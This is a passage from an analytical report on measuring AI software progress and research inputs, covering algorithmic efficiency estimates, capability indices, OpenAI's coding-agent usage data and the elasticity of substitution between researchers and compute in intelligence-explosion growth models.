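Three of the four estimates are close to three, but the intervals are too wide for this to show much agreement. The oldest estimate may also be biased, because the developers with the best algorithms tend to have the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the two contributions in historical data. In a 2025 note, Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress by an order of magnitude.

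The last row of the table covers the cost of running a model, which is more directly relevant to how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can support. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They collected archived prices and multiplied them by the number of tokens (pieces of text) that each model used on the benchmark. Price per token alone would have been misleading, because newer reasoning models are cheaper per token but use many more tokens.

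On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year. Part of that decline came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The estimate for software alone includes only models whose weights anyone can download, since competition leaves little profit on those, and excludes a 30 per cent annual fall in hardware costs. On that basis, the cost fell 3.22-fold a year.

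This estimate rests on 35 price observations, all from models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When every open model is included, the price of a given score falls only about 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware more than accounts for that fall, so the software figure drops to 0.85. This would mean that efficiency got slightly worse, although the interval includes a modest gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. That is reasonable, but excluding models that failed to improve on earlier ones tends to bias the estimate upward.

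Some of the saving may also come from extra training compute. A developer can train a small model for longer, or train it on the outputs of a large one, and then run it with less compute. Tadepalli cites an older study which found that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute could save about one order of magnitude of inference compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, that training compute has to be taken from other uses.

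### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates rest on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with older methods.

Researchers replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, expecting to account for the 22,000-fold gain that a 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. Their experiments explained less than a factor of ten, and other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten. Together these make less than a hundredfold gain over eleven years, or less than about 1.5 times a year.

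The gains from individual improvements didn't multiply together. Undoing four improvements one at a time suggested a combined gain of 3.43, but the loss from undoing all four at once was only a factor of 1.33. Combining the gains that each new method reports separately would therefore exaggerate progress.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard language networks before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The modern transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of performance and a twenty-sixth to reach a harder one. The error that training can remove scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that the factor by which the transformer reduces compute grows roughly as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's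 compute.

The other gain that depended on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Guidance from 2020 favoured larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Following the earlier guidance became less efficient as training runs grew.

Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined give a 6,930-fold gain. These two changes account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years for the other improvements, or 9 per cent a year.

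The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 frontier used roughly a million times as much compute. A revised analysis starts from a lower total of 3,360 and varies the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, which moves the total between 485 and 35,860. The gap itself could also be too wide, because nobody has put as much effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale as into tuning transformers. Still, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that C = A × T is wrong for the historical record, and the direction of the result looks solid, though its size looks uncertain.

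If the compute saved by a newer method depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method the analyst compares it against. Suppose developers invented nothing new and trained the same modern design with more compute each year. Efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the software progress recorded in historical studies may therefore come from applying more compute to ideas that were already several years old.

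### What happens if compute stops growing

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume a fixed stock of chips, so this is where scale dependence matters most. The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, has this formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

The table below holds compute at 100, in arbitrary units, while algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling.

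| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The two formulas agree until A reaches 100. After that, capability under the second formula stays at T², and the extra algorithmic progress has no effect until someone buys more chips. If compute then rose to 400, capability would jump to 160,000.

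At that point, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency would fall to zero, and so would the whole product in the loop condition. Capability would then be T², so one per cent more compute would still raise it by two per cent. An analyst who measured that response and assumed the same response to algorithms would use an elasticity of two instead of zero. The residual C/T would equal T, so software would also seem to improve exactly as fast as compute grew, whether or not researchers had achieved anything.

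Nobody proposes this formula as a realistic description. A milder possibility is that better algorithms steepen the relation between compute and performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how smaller developers might catch up with the frontier, leaves this out of its model for simplicity and argues that including it would not change the results. A steeper relation sets no hard ceiling on progress. A new algorithm still helps when compute is fixed, but its benefit no longer grows each year with the size of training runs. The stock of chips might also be fixed at a level that is enormous by past standards, in which case an algorithm that helps only in large runs would still be usable. Software progress could therefore continue on fixed compute, but scale dependence means that past rates probably overstate how fast it would be.

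Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reply to this. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget. If the stock of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might shift their efforts to getting more out of existing chips, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

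It's hard to know how much weight to give this. Although university researchers worked with small budgets throughout the period, Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains for small models. But their experiments mostly covered methods that became standard in large models, and would have missed tricks that help only small ones. No major developer has yet had to work for years on a fixed stock of chips, so there is no record of what one would find.

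### The awkwardness of capability scores

A residual can be no more accurate than the output measure used to calculate it. Most of this work relies on two measures, neither of which was designed for a growth model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The method chooses the values that best fit the actual scores. Analysts can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

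The index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. A one per cent rise in the index is therefore meaningless, but growth models need percentages. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so that each additional point is a fixed percentage gain.

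In the regression, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Each doubling therefore raises the exponential of the index about 90-fold, which is implausibly large as a measure of capability in any ordinary sense. The figure is usable only alongside a measure of how much one point of the same index adds to research, and there is hardly any data on that. Encouragingly, the index has risen in close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, as it would if the elasticity were constant.

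The time horizon has more natural units. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on many of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

Since the horizon is a length of time, it makes sense to say that it has doubled. But long horizons are hard to measure. Tadepalli notes that METR estimates that 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more but has human timings for only five of them, and that the longest measured task took 18.5 hours. A horizon of several days would therefore rest largely on guesses about how long people need. The people doing the timed tasks also earned bonuses for speed, and the average counts only successful attempts.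 Both tend to make tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional.

The tasks also differ from real research in that they have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and need little outside context. METR checks each task for sixteen features that make work messy, and the average task has 3.2. A model could improve a lot at such tasks without improving as much at deciding which experiment to run.

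The relation between compute and the time horizon is also less certain than the residual method requires. Whitfill and colleagues found that a single slope fitted their 30 data points well, but the points came from only two model families, and the curve seemed to flatten at the top. If larger models gain less from extra compute, γ is lower at the frontier, and the same growth in time horizons implies faster software progress.

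### How much of the growth is software?

The same arithmetic can split time-horizon growth between software and compute. Tadepalli uses a software rate of 1.27, from Whitfill and colleagues, and a compute rate of 1.50. The software share is then 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46 per cent, with a range from 31 to 71 per cent. With the 2024 pretraining estimate for software, the share is 40 per cent. A separate decomposition, based on the benchmark-combining method behind the ECI, gives 52 per cent.

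These estimates look similar, but they are sensitive to the rate of software progress. At ten times a year, the share would be about 60 per cent. The result also depends on the period measured. In METR's current figures, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days since 2023. With the same γ and compute growth as in the rough calculation above, the faster trend implies software progress of nearly 16 times a year and a software share of about 65 per cent. Tadepalli combines the faster trend with the 46 per cent share, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation, although 65 per cent is within the range he allows.

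Software progress may really have sped up after 2023, perhaps because of reasoning models. γ may also be higher for newer models, or developers may have been using more compute than outsiders assumed. The residual is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The split gives a first guess at what would happen if training compute stopped growing. With a software share of 46 per cent, a time horizon that now doubles every 131 days would take about 285 days to double. Whitfill and colleagues expect a larger slowdown, because in their model experiment compute drives software progress, and it would stop growing too. The residual estimate of 3.5 times a year doesn't depend on this assumption.

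### Progress that is really better data

The residual includes everything that isn't compute, and a large part of it may not be algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that the main source of improvement has been better training data, including better-filtered web text and the material that companies spend large sums on for the later stages of training.

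The retraining experiments don't rule this out, since Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data. Their total is about a third of the 22,000-fold figure, and they list data selection as one possible reason for the gap. They also cite a comparison in which one carefully filtered dataset gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. These differences are substantial, but on their own they aren't enough to support the word "most" for pretraining. The case is probably stronger for later training, which the historical estimates barely cover.

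The kind of data responsible for the improvement matters much for a growth model. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text was probably a one-time boost, because developers can remove the junk only once. Data for later stages of training may be easier to keep expanding. Much of it is practice problems with automatic checks, which AI systems could help write, and that would strengthen the feedback loop.

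Data also costs money, but the Jones equation does not include it. If companies have been buying much more data every year, some of the progress attributed to researchers in the equation came from that spending, and the return to research is lower than it appears. Checking this would require figures on laboratories' data spending, and hardly any exist.

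## Measuring what goes into AI research: people, experiments and AI labour

An estimate of the return to research depends as much on how fast research input grows as on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. People, experiments and AI labour are measured in different units, so analysts need a growth rate for each and a rule for combining them.

### Combining unlike inputs

Ho and Whitfill weighted OpenAI's staff and compute by their shares of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same rule to three inputs:

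g(R) = S(L) × g(L) + S(E) × g(E) + S(K) × g(K)

L stands for human researchers, E for experiment compute, and K for the inference compute that runs AI research workers. Each S is an input's share of research spending. Each g is an input's growth rate in log points, the natural logarithm of the factor by which it grows in a year. For example, an input that triples in a year grows by about 1.1 log points.

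The rule rests on the assumption of cost minimisation, which means that the laboratory gets its research input as cheaply as it can. The last dollar it spends on salaries must then add as much to research input as the last dollar it spends on chips. Otherwise it could get more from the same budget by moving a dollar from one to the other. For an input X with price p, this means

p = μ × ∂R/∂X

where μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by X gives

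pX = μ × R × ε(R,X)

The left-hand side is the amount the laboratory spends on X, so the laboratory spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. The elasticities add up to one if doubling every input doubles R. Cunningham and colleagues can define R so that this holds, because R has no natural unit and λ absorbs any diminishing returns. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, and the rule follows.

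Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends 30 per cent of its research budget on people, 65 per cent on compute for experiments and 5 per cent on compute for inference. Its research staff grows 2.5-fold a year, and both kinds of compute grow 3.3-fold. Research input then grows by 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.65 × 1.19 + 0.05 × 1.19, or about 1.1 log points a year, so it roughly triples each year.

Real laboratories may not minimise costs. If a company can't get as many chips as it wants at the going price, another dollar spent on compute would add more to research than another dollar spent on salaries, and the compute share understates the elasticity. Companies also sign contracts for chips long before they know how useful the chips will be. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect what the company believes each input is worth. That's fair, but the belief could easily be wrong for an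 input as new as AI labour.

The rule holds at any given moment, however easily the inputs can replace one another. But the shares can change as the inputs grow at different rates, so an analyst who uses one year's shares for a whole decade is also assuming that the shares stay constant.

### Researchers

The best public data on researcher numbers cover all employees. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They also cite Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024.

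Total staff includes people who sell products or negotiate contracts, and a company with a fast-growing business may hire them faster than it hires researchers. If total staff grows 2.5-fold in a year while the research share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the number of researchers only doubles. In the invented example, counting only researchers lowers the growth of research input from 1.11 to 1.04 log points. Even raising headcount growth from twofold to threefold changes the result by only 0.12 log points, because people account for less than a third of the budget.

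Differences between researchers may matter more. A headcount counts a new graduate the same as the scientist who runs the training programme, so it would not show a decline in average experience as a company expands. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. Under the spending rule, each group could then be a separate input, weighted by its pay.

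Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and others that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Ho and Whitfill also settled on a third for OpenAI, although the cost of training particular models differs from a company's whole research budget.

### Experiment compute

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (October 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs, which produce the weights of released models, used about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute that year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu found similar proportions for Chinese companies in March 2026, and another group found them for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These developers are quite different,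 so the finding that final runs are a small part of the total looks fairly solid.

The makeup of the 90 per cent is less clear. The category includes small tests of new ideas, but by this definition it also includes a large training run that the company abandoned. It would also include AI agents working for researchers unless the analyst counts them separately, a distinction that matters now, though it hardly did in 2024.

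The figure is also a share of compute, whereas the spending rule requires a share of the whole research budget, including salaries. If compute takes 70 per cent of the budget and experiments take 90 per cent of the compute, experiments take 63 per cent of the budget.

There is no published series for the growth of experiment compute, so Cunningham and colleagues use the growth rate of the total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that this stock is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. The stock is worldwide and includes chips used to serve customers. Ho and Whitfill estimated slightly faster growth for OpenAI's compute, at 3.7-fold a year.

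Either figure gives the growth of experiment compute only if experiments use a constant share of the chips. If their share of a laboratory's compute fell from 90 to 80 per cent in a year while the total grew 3.3-fold, experiment compute would grow only 2.9-fold. One or two such shifts wouldn't affect the estimate much, but a steady drift in the share would bias it every year.

An analyst could also estimate the growth of research input without counting people and chips, by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. If spending grows by 0.9 log points while prices fall by 0.2 on average, research input grows by 1.1. This method needs spending figures for several years, and Cunningham and colleagues note that Denain and Wu's estimates do not yet form a series. It also needs a price index built for these inputs, because computing power gets cheaper every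 year while researchers do not.

### Inference compute

Cunningham and colleagues list the available data for each input, and their entry for inference compute is "No data available." Outsiders mostly infer a company's compute from its chips, filings and reported costs. It is very hard to tell from these whether a chip is running an agent for the company's own researchers or the same model for a customer. Until coding agents became useful, the amount of inference compute used for research was also probably too small for anyone to bother measuring.

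Cunningham and colleagues found only one figure. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The spending rule can't be applied without the starting share, which is missing. Rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent and from 0.1 to 10 per cent are both hundredfold, but the second gives inference ten times the final weight. Cunningham and colleagues judged that the share was probably still low and assumed that total research input triples every year. They also note that their figure for software progress dates from 2024, before the surge in coding inference.

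### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September 2026, gives much more detail. It describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code to carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. The August figures in the table come from the September report. The others come from *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's summary of the November report.

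| Measure | Earlier value | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher, per day at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June 2026, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the researchers worked.

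The median researcher's use quadrupled in about two months, which fits the finding in Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The growth has not been smooth, though. By the software developer Simon Willison's description of the September chart, the median researcher's daily use was near zero in February and about $150 in June, stayed level into July, and then rose steeply to about $600 by late August. The median OpenAI researcher was already generating more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues.

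Running time grew much more slowly, by a factor of less than two between August and October. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models, or each agent may have processed more text per hour. The dollar figure also describes the median researcher, while running time is an average. The growth model needs the total computing power that agents used across the research organisation, which neither measure provides.

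The median is also a poor guide to the total when a few people use far more than the rest. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the November report's figure for top users as $23,000 a day.

OpenAI's November report also compares agent use with the cost of human labour, which is close to the comparison the spending rule requires. As a rough estimate, the median figure of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, a number assumed for illustration, agent use at list prices equals 60 per cent of labour costs. But the company doesn't pay itself list prices, so the right price is the value of whatever else it could have done with the same chips. That could be lower if the list price includes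 a large profit.

### How much of the agents' work is useful?

An agent-workday is clearly worth less than a human workday. In a survey of 101 people in the November report, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If we take that answer literally and assume the alternative was no agents at all, a team at 60 per cent strength with agents is worth a full team without them. The agents then add about two-thirds of a researcher for each remaining researcher. Dividing this by 5.7 agent-workdays makes an agent-workday worth roughly an eighth of a human one. The arithmetic is crude, but it shows why running time alone can't measure AI labour.

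One reason is that agents contribute more to some parts of research than to others. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help declined, and one team stopped holding support sessions because so few people came.

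Agents' success rates also vary by task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. This matters for the feedback loop because better inference software would let more AI workers run on the same chips.

It is hard to know how much of the rise in success comes from better models. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so people may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. If researchers instead began trusting agents with harder problems, the rise could understate how much the models improved, although the separate figures for each task length should remove part of that effect.

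OpenAI's measure of success also has problems. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. According to a comment on the version of *Research acceleration* posted to the online forum LessWrong, the data were a random 2 per cent sample of conversations from January to July. The report also counted tasks as successful when people had helped. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures in the table, by contrast, count only tasks that agents finished without help.

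These rates are well below what benchmark results might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, time horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own research. Some real requests may have been impossible to fulfil, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, converting benchmark scores directly into AI labour would probably overestimate that labour by a lot.

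In interviews for the November report, people at OpenAI complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for pretraining the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Experiments and other outputs

Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting agents. In the September report, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this rise accompanied greater use of Codex, but also that its available compute had grown significantly. With more compute, researchers would have run more experiments even if they hadn't used Codex more.

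Experiments per researcher may have nearly levelled off by November while token use kept climbing, according to an anonymous LessWrong user's reading of the charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026). This is weak evidence. If it is right, a shortage of compute for experiments would be an obvious explanation, but researchers may also have been running fewer, larger experiments or using agents to choose them better.

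OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because compute will limit it and the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Its count of "researchers" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its usage data cover most but not all coding agents. OpenAI considers measures such as lines of code easy to gather but hard to interpret, since nobody knows how they relate to research progress.

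The November report also includes a capability series for OpenAI's own models, called OpenAI ECI. This could be valuable for fitting a growth model because it comes from the same company as the data on agents. But a match between the two would be hard to interpret without figures for training and experiment compute over the same months, since more compute also raises capability.

No other laboratory has published comparable detail. Naam criticises Anthropic for this and thinks Google is starting to follow OpenAI's example. Anthropic does estimate the share of its research and development work that its Claude models lead, which The Rundown AI puts at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. It also doesn't measure how much inference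 compute Anthropic used.

### What a surge in AI labour does to the total

The invented example shows how much the missing data on inference could matter. Suppose inference compute grows 100-fold in six months instead of 3.3-fold a year, and everything else stays the same. A 100-fold rise adds 4.6 to the natural log of inference compute, so over six months the annual growth rate is 9.2.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth before the surge | Contribution | Growth during the surge | Contribution |
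|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Experiment compute | 65% | 1.19 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 0.78 |
| Inference compute | 5% | 1.19 | 0.06 | 9.21 | 0.46 |
| Research input | 100% | | 1.11 | | 1.51 |

A surge in an input that takes one-twentieth of the budget raises the growth of research input from about 1.1 to about 1.5 log points a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year throughout, dividing its growth rate by that of research input gives a return to research of 0.99 before the surge and 0.73 during it.

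The table probably exaggerates the effect over the full six months, because it holds the inference share at 5 per cent throughout. But OpenAI's hundredfold figure was for growth in the share itself. If inference ended the period at 5 per cent of the budget, it began at 0.05 per cent and averaged about 1 per cent. The growth rate of research input then averaged about 1.2 and reached 1.5 only at the end.

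Agent use may since have risen well past 5 per cent of the research budget. If spending on experiments keeps the same proportion to salaries as before, $600,000 a year of agent use by the researcher who costs $1 million would be about 16 per cent of the budget at list prices. It would be about 9 per cent if the true cost is half the list price. At 9 per cent, with use doubling every month, inference alone would add about 0.7 log points a year to the growth of research input, bringing it to about 1.7.

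Dividing the growth of efficiency by 1.7 would give a much lower return to research, but that would not mean research had become less productive. Efficiency takes time to respond to the extra effort, and an input that doubles every month is far from a balanced growth path.

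## Whether research labour can replace experiment compute

AI labour at OpenAI has recently grown much faster than any company can add chips. This imbalance would become extreme in a software intelligence explosion, where ever more AI researchers would share a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics expect progress to stall then, because researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Extra researchers could plan the experiments better, but only up to a point. Because ideas get harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments than the one before, so progress on fixed compute would eventually slow.

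How far this argument holds depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can take the place of experiment compute. (Tadepalli also uses a σ, but his concerns substitution between research tasks, and he leaves experiment compute to future work.)

### How much extra labour adds when chips are fixed

Economists usually model substitution with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

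R = [α E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

E is experiment compute and L is research labour, including people and AI workers. The weight α sets the importance of compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the Cobb-Douglas function, R = E^α L^(1−α).

If both inputs start at one, α is the initial elasticity of research input with respect to compute. Under cost minimisation, α also equals compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two-thirds for OpenAI. In the table, α is 2/3, labour increases 100-fold and experiment compute stays at one.

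| σ | Research input after the rise | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Elasticity with respect to labour after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 4.6 | none | 0.33 |
| 2 | 16 | none | 0.83 |

At σ = 0.5, using 100 times as much labour with the same compute multiplies research input by 1/(2/3 + 1/300), or 1.49, and no amount of labour can raise it above 1.5 times its original level. There is a ceiling whenever σ is below one. If labour and compute had equal weights, instead of 1/3 and 2/3, the same increase in labour would multiply research input by 2.0, 10 and 30 for σ = 0.5, 1 and 2.

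Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the Jones equation. They assume that an AI can fully replace a human researcher, and that the number of copies a laboratory can run rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If σ is above one, software alone produces an explosion when the return to research, r, exceeds one. If σ is one, an explosion requires (1−α) × r to exceed one, so r must exceed three when α is two-thirds. If σ is below one, an explosion requires a negative β, which they find fairly implausible.

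These conditions describe the long run. If σ is only slightly below one, the ceiling can be very high, and progress might speed up for a long time before getting near it.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI companies from data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

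Their method needs no measure of software progress. It relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher quadruples if σ is 2 but rises by about 40 per cent if σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu regressed the left-hand side on the price ratio, with a separate constant for each company. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so L is the number of staff.

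They were concerned that this version ignores the size of frontier models. As training runs grow, a realistic test of a new method may need to grow too. So they tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models:

N = x × E/T

T is training compute, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full run, x is 1,000. One such experiment costs p × T/x, and substituting this price into the same condition gives

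ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

If x doesn't change over time, it only affects the constant. In practice, the second regression is the first with training compute added as a control. The table shows the estimates of σ from both, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data and method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
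| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate outside changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the main estimates, labour and compute are strong substitutes in the first version and nearly perfect complements in the second. The second version's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42, which are still too small to reconcile the two results.

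### Why one definition reverses the answer

In an invented example, wages stay level over several years while the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was. A company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training runs both grow a thousandfold. Compute per researcher therefore rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies a σ of 2.

If experiments are counted at frontier scale instead, the company can run as many as before, so experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. Each one uses a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. A tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold price rise implies a σ of 0.5. The company is the same in both calculations, but the input in the first got cheaper and the company bought far more of it, while the input in the second got more expensive and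 the company mostly kept buying it.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The data for the first are somewhat better. But if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ roughly unchanged, and instead σ fell sharply. This is evidence against the first version, but it doesn't establish the second, because adding a variable to a wrong model can make the estimate worse.

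The second version also has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they took it to be one-third of training compute for every company in every year. The ratio comes from a report in the news outlet The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using a fixed ratio makes E/T constant, which means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the excellent fit (98 per cent of the variation) is weak evidence for the model.

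The one-third figure is itself doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which would mean that experiments used much more compute than training, though the two sources may distinguish experiments from training differently. An error in the ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if it is the same factor every year, but it may if the factor changed over time.

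The figures for wages and compute prices also involve guesswork. Financial statements cover pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each company was probably using at the time. But most AI companies buy many of their chips, and Nvidia's dominance makes the market far from competitive.

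### Estimates from elsewhere

An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), estimated that σ is close to one. It related the improvement of 136 computer vision models over earlier work to each model's training compute and the skill of its research team, which a neural network estimated from the team's publication records. Across 10,000 resamples of the data, the estimates of σ clustered tightly around one, and were slightly above one for the tasks with the most data.

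This is weaker support for Cobb-Douglas than it looks. Besiroglu and colleagues simplified the estimation by using an approximation to the CES function that is accurate only near σ = 1. Their compute figure also includes only the published model's training compute and leaves out the trial runs that led to it. A bigger training run improves accuracy directly, even if nobody discovers a new method. So their σ describes how skill and compute combine in building one good model, which may have little to do with how researchers and experiments combine in finding new methods.

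Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing to illustrate how strong such bottlenecks can be. The estimate, by the economists Oberfield and Raval, puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought calculates that a value of about 0.7 would cap software progress at roughly six times today's pace if labour and compute have equal weights, and at less than three times if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

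Forethought argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research, because researchers can run smaller experiments or stop failing ones early, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. Estimates of how easily labour can replace capital also tend to come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while the forecasts apply them to changes of many orders of magnitude.

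### Why the historical record says little

Past software progress provides no evidence about σ if labour and compute grew at the same rate. In the CES function, multiplying both labour and compute by k multiplies research input by k for any σ and any weights, so the predicted path of software progress is the same for every σ.

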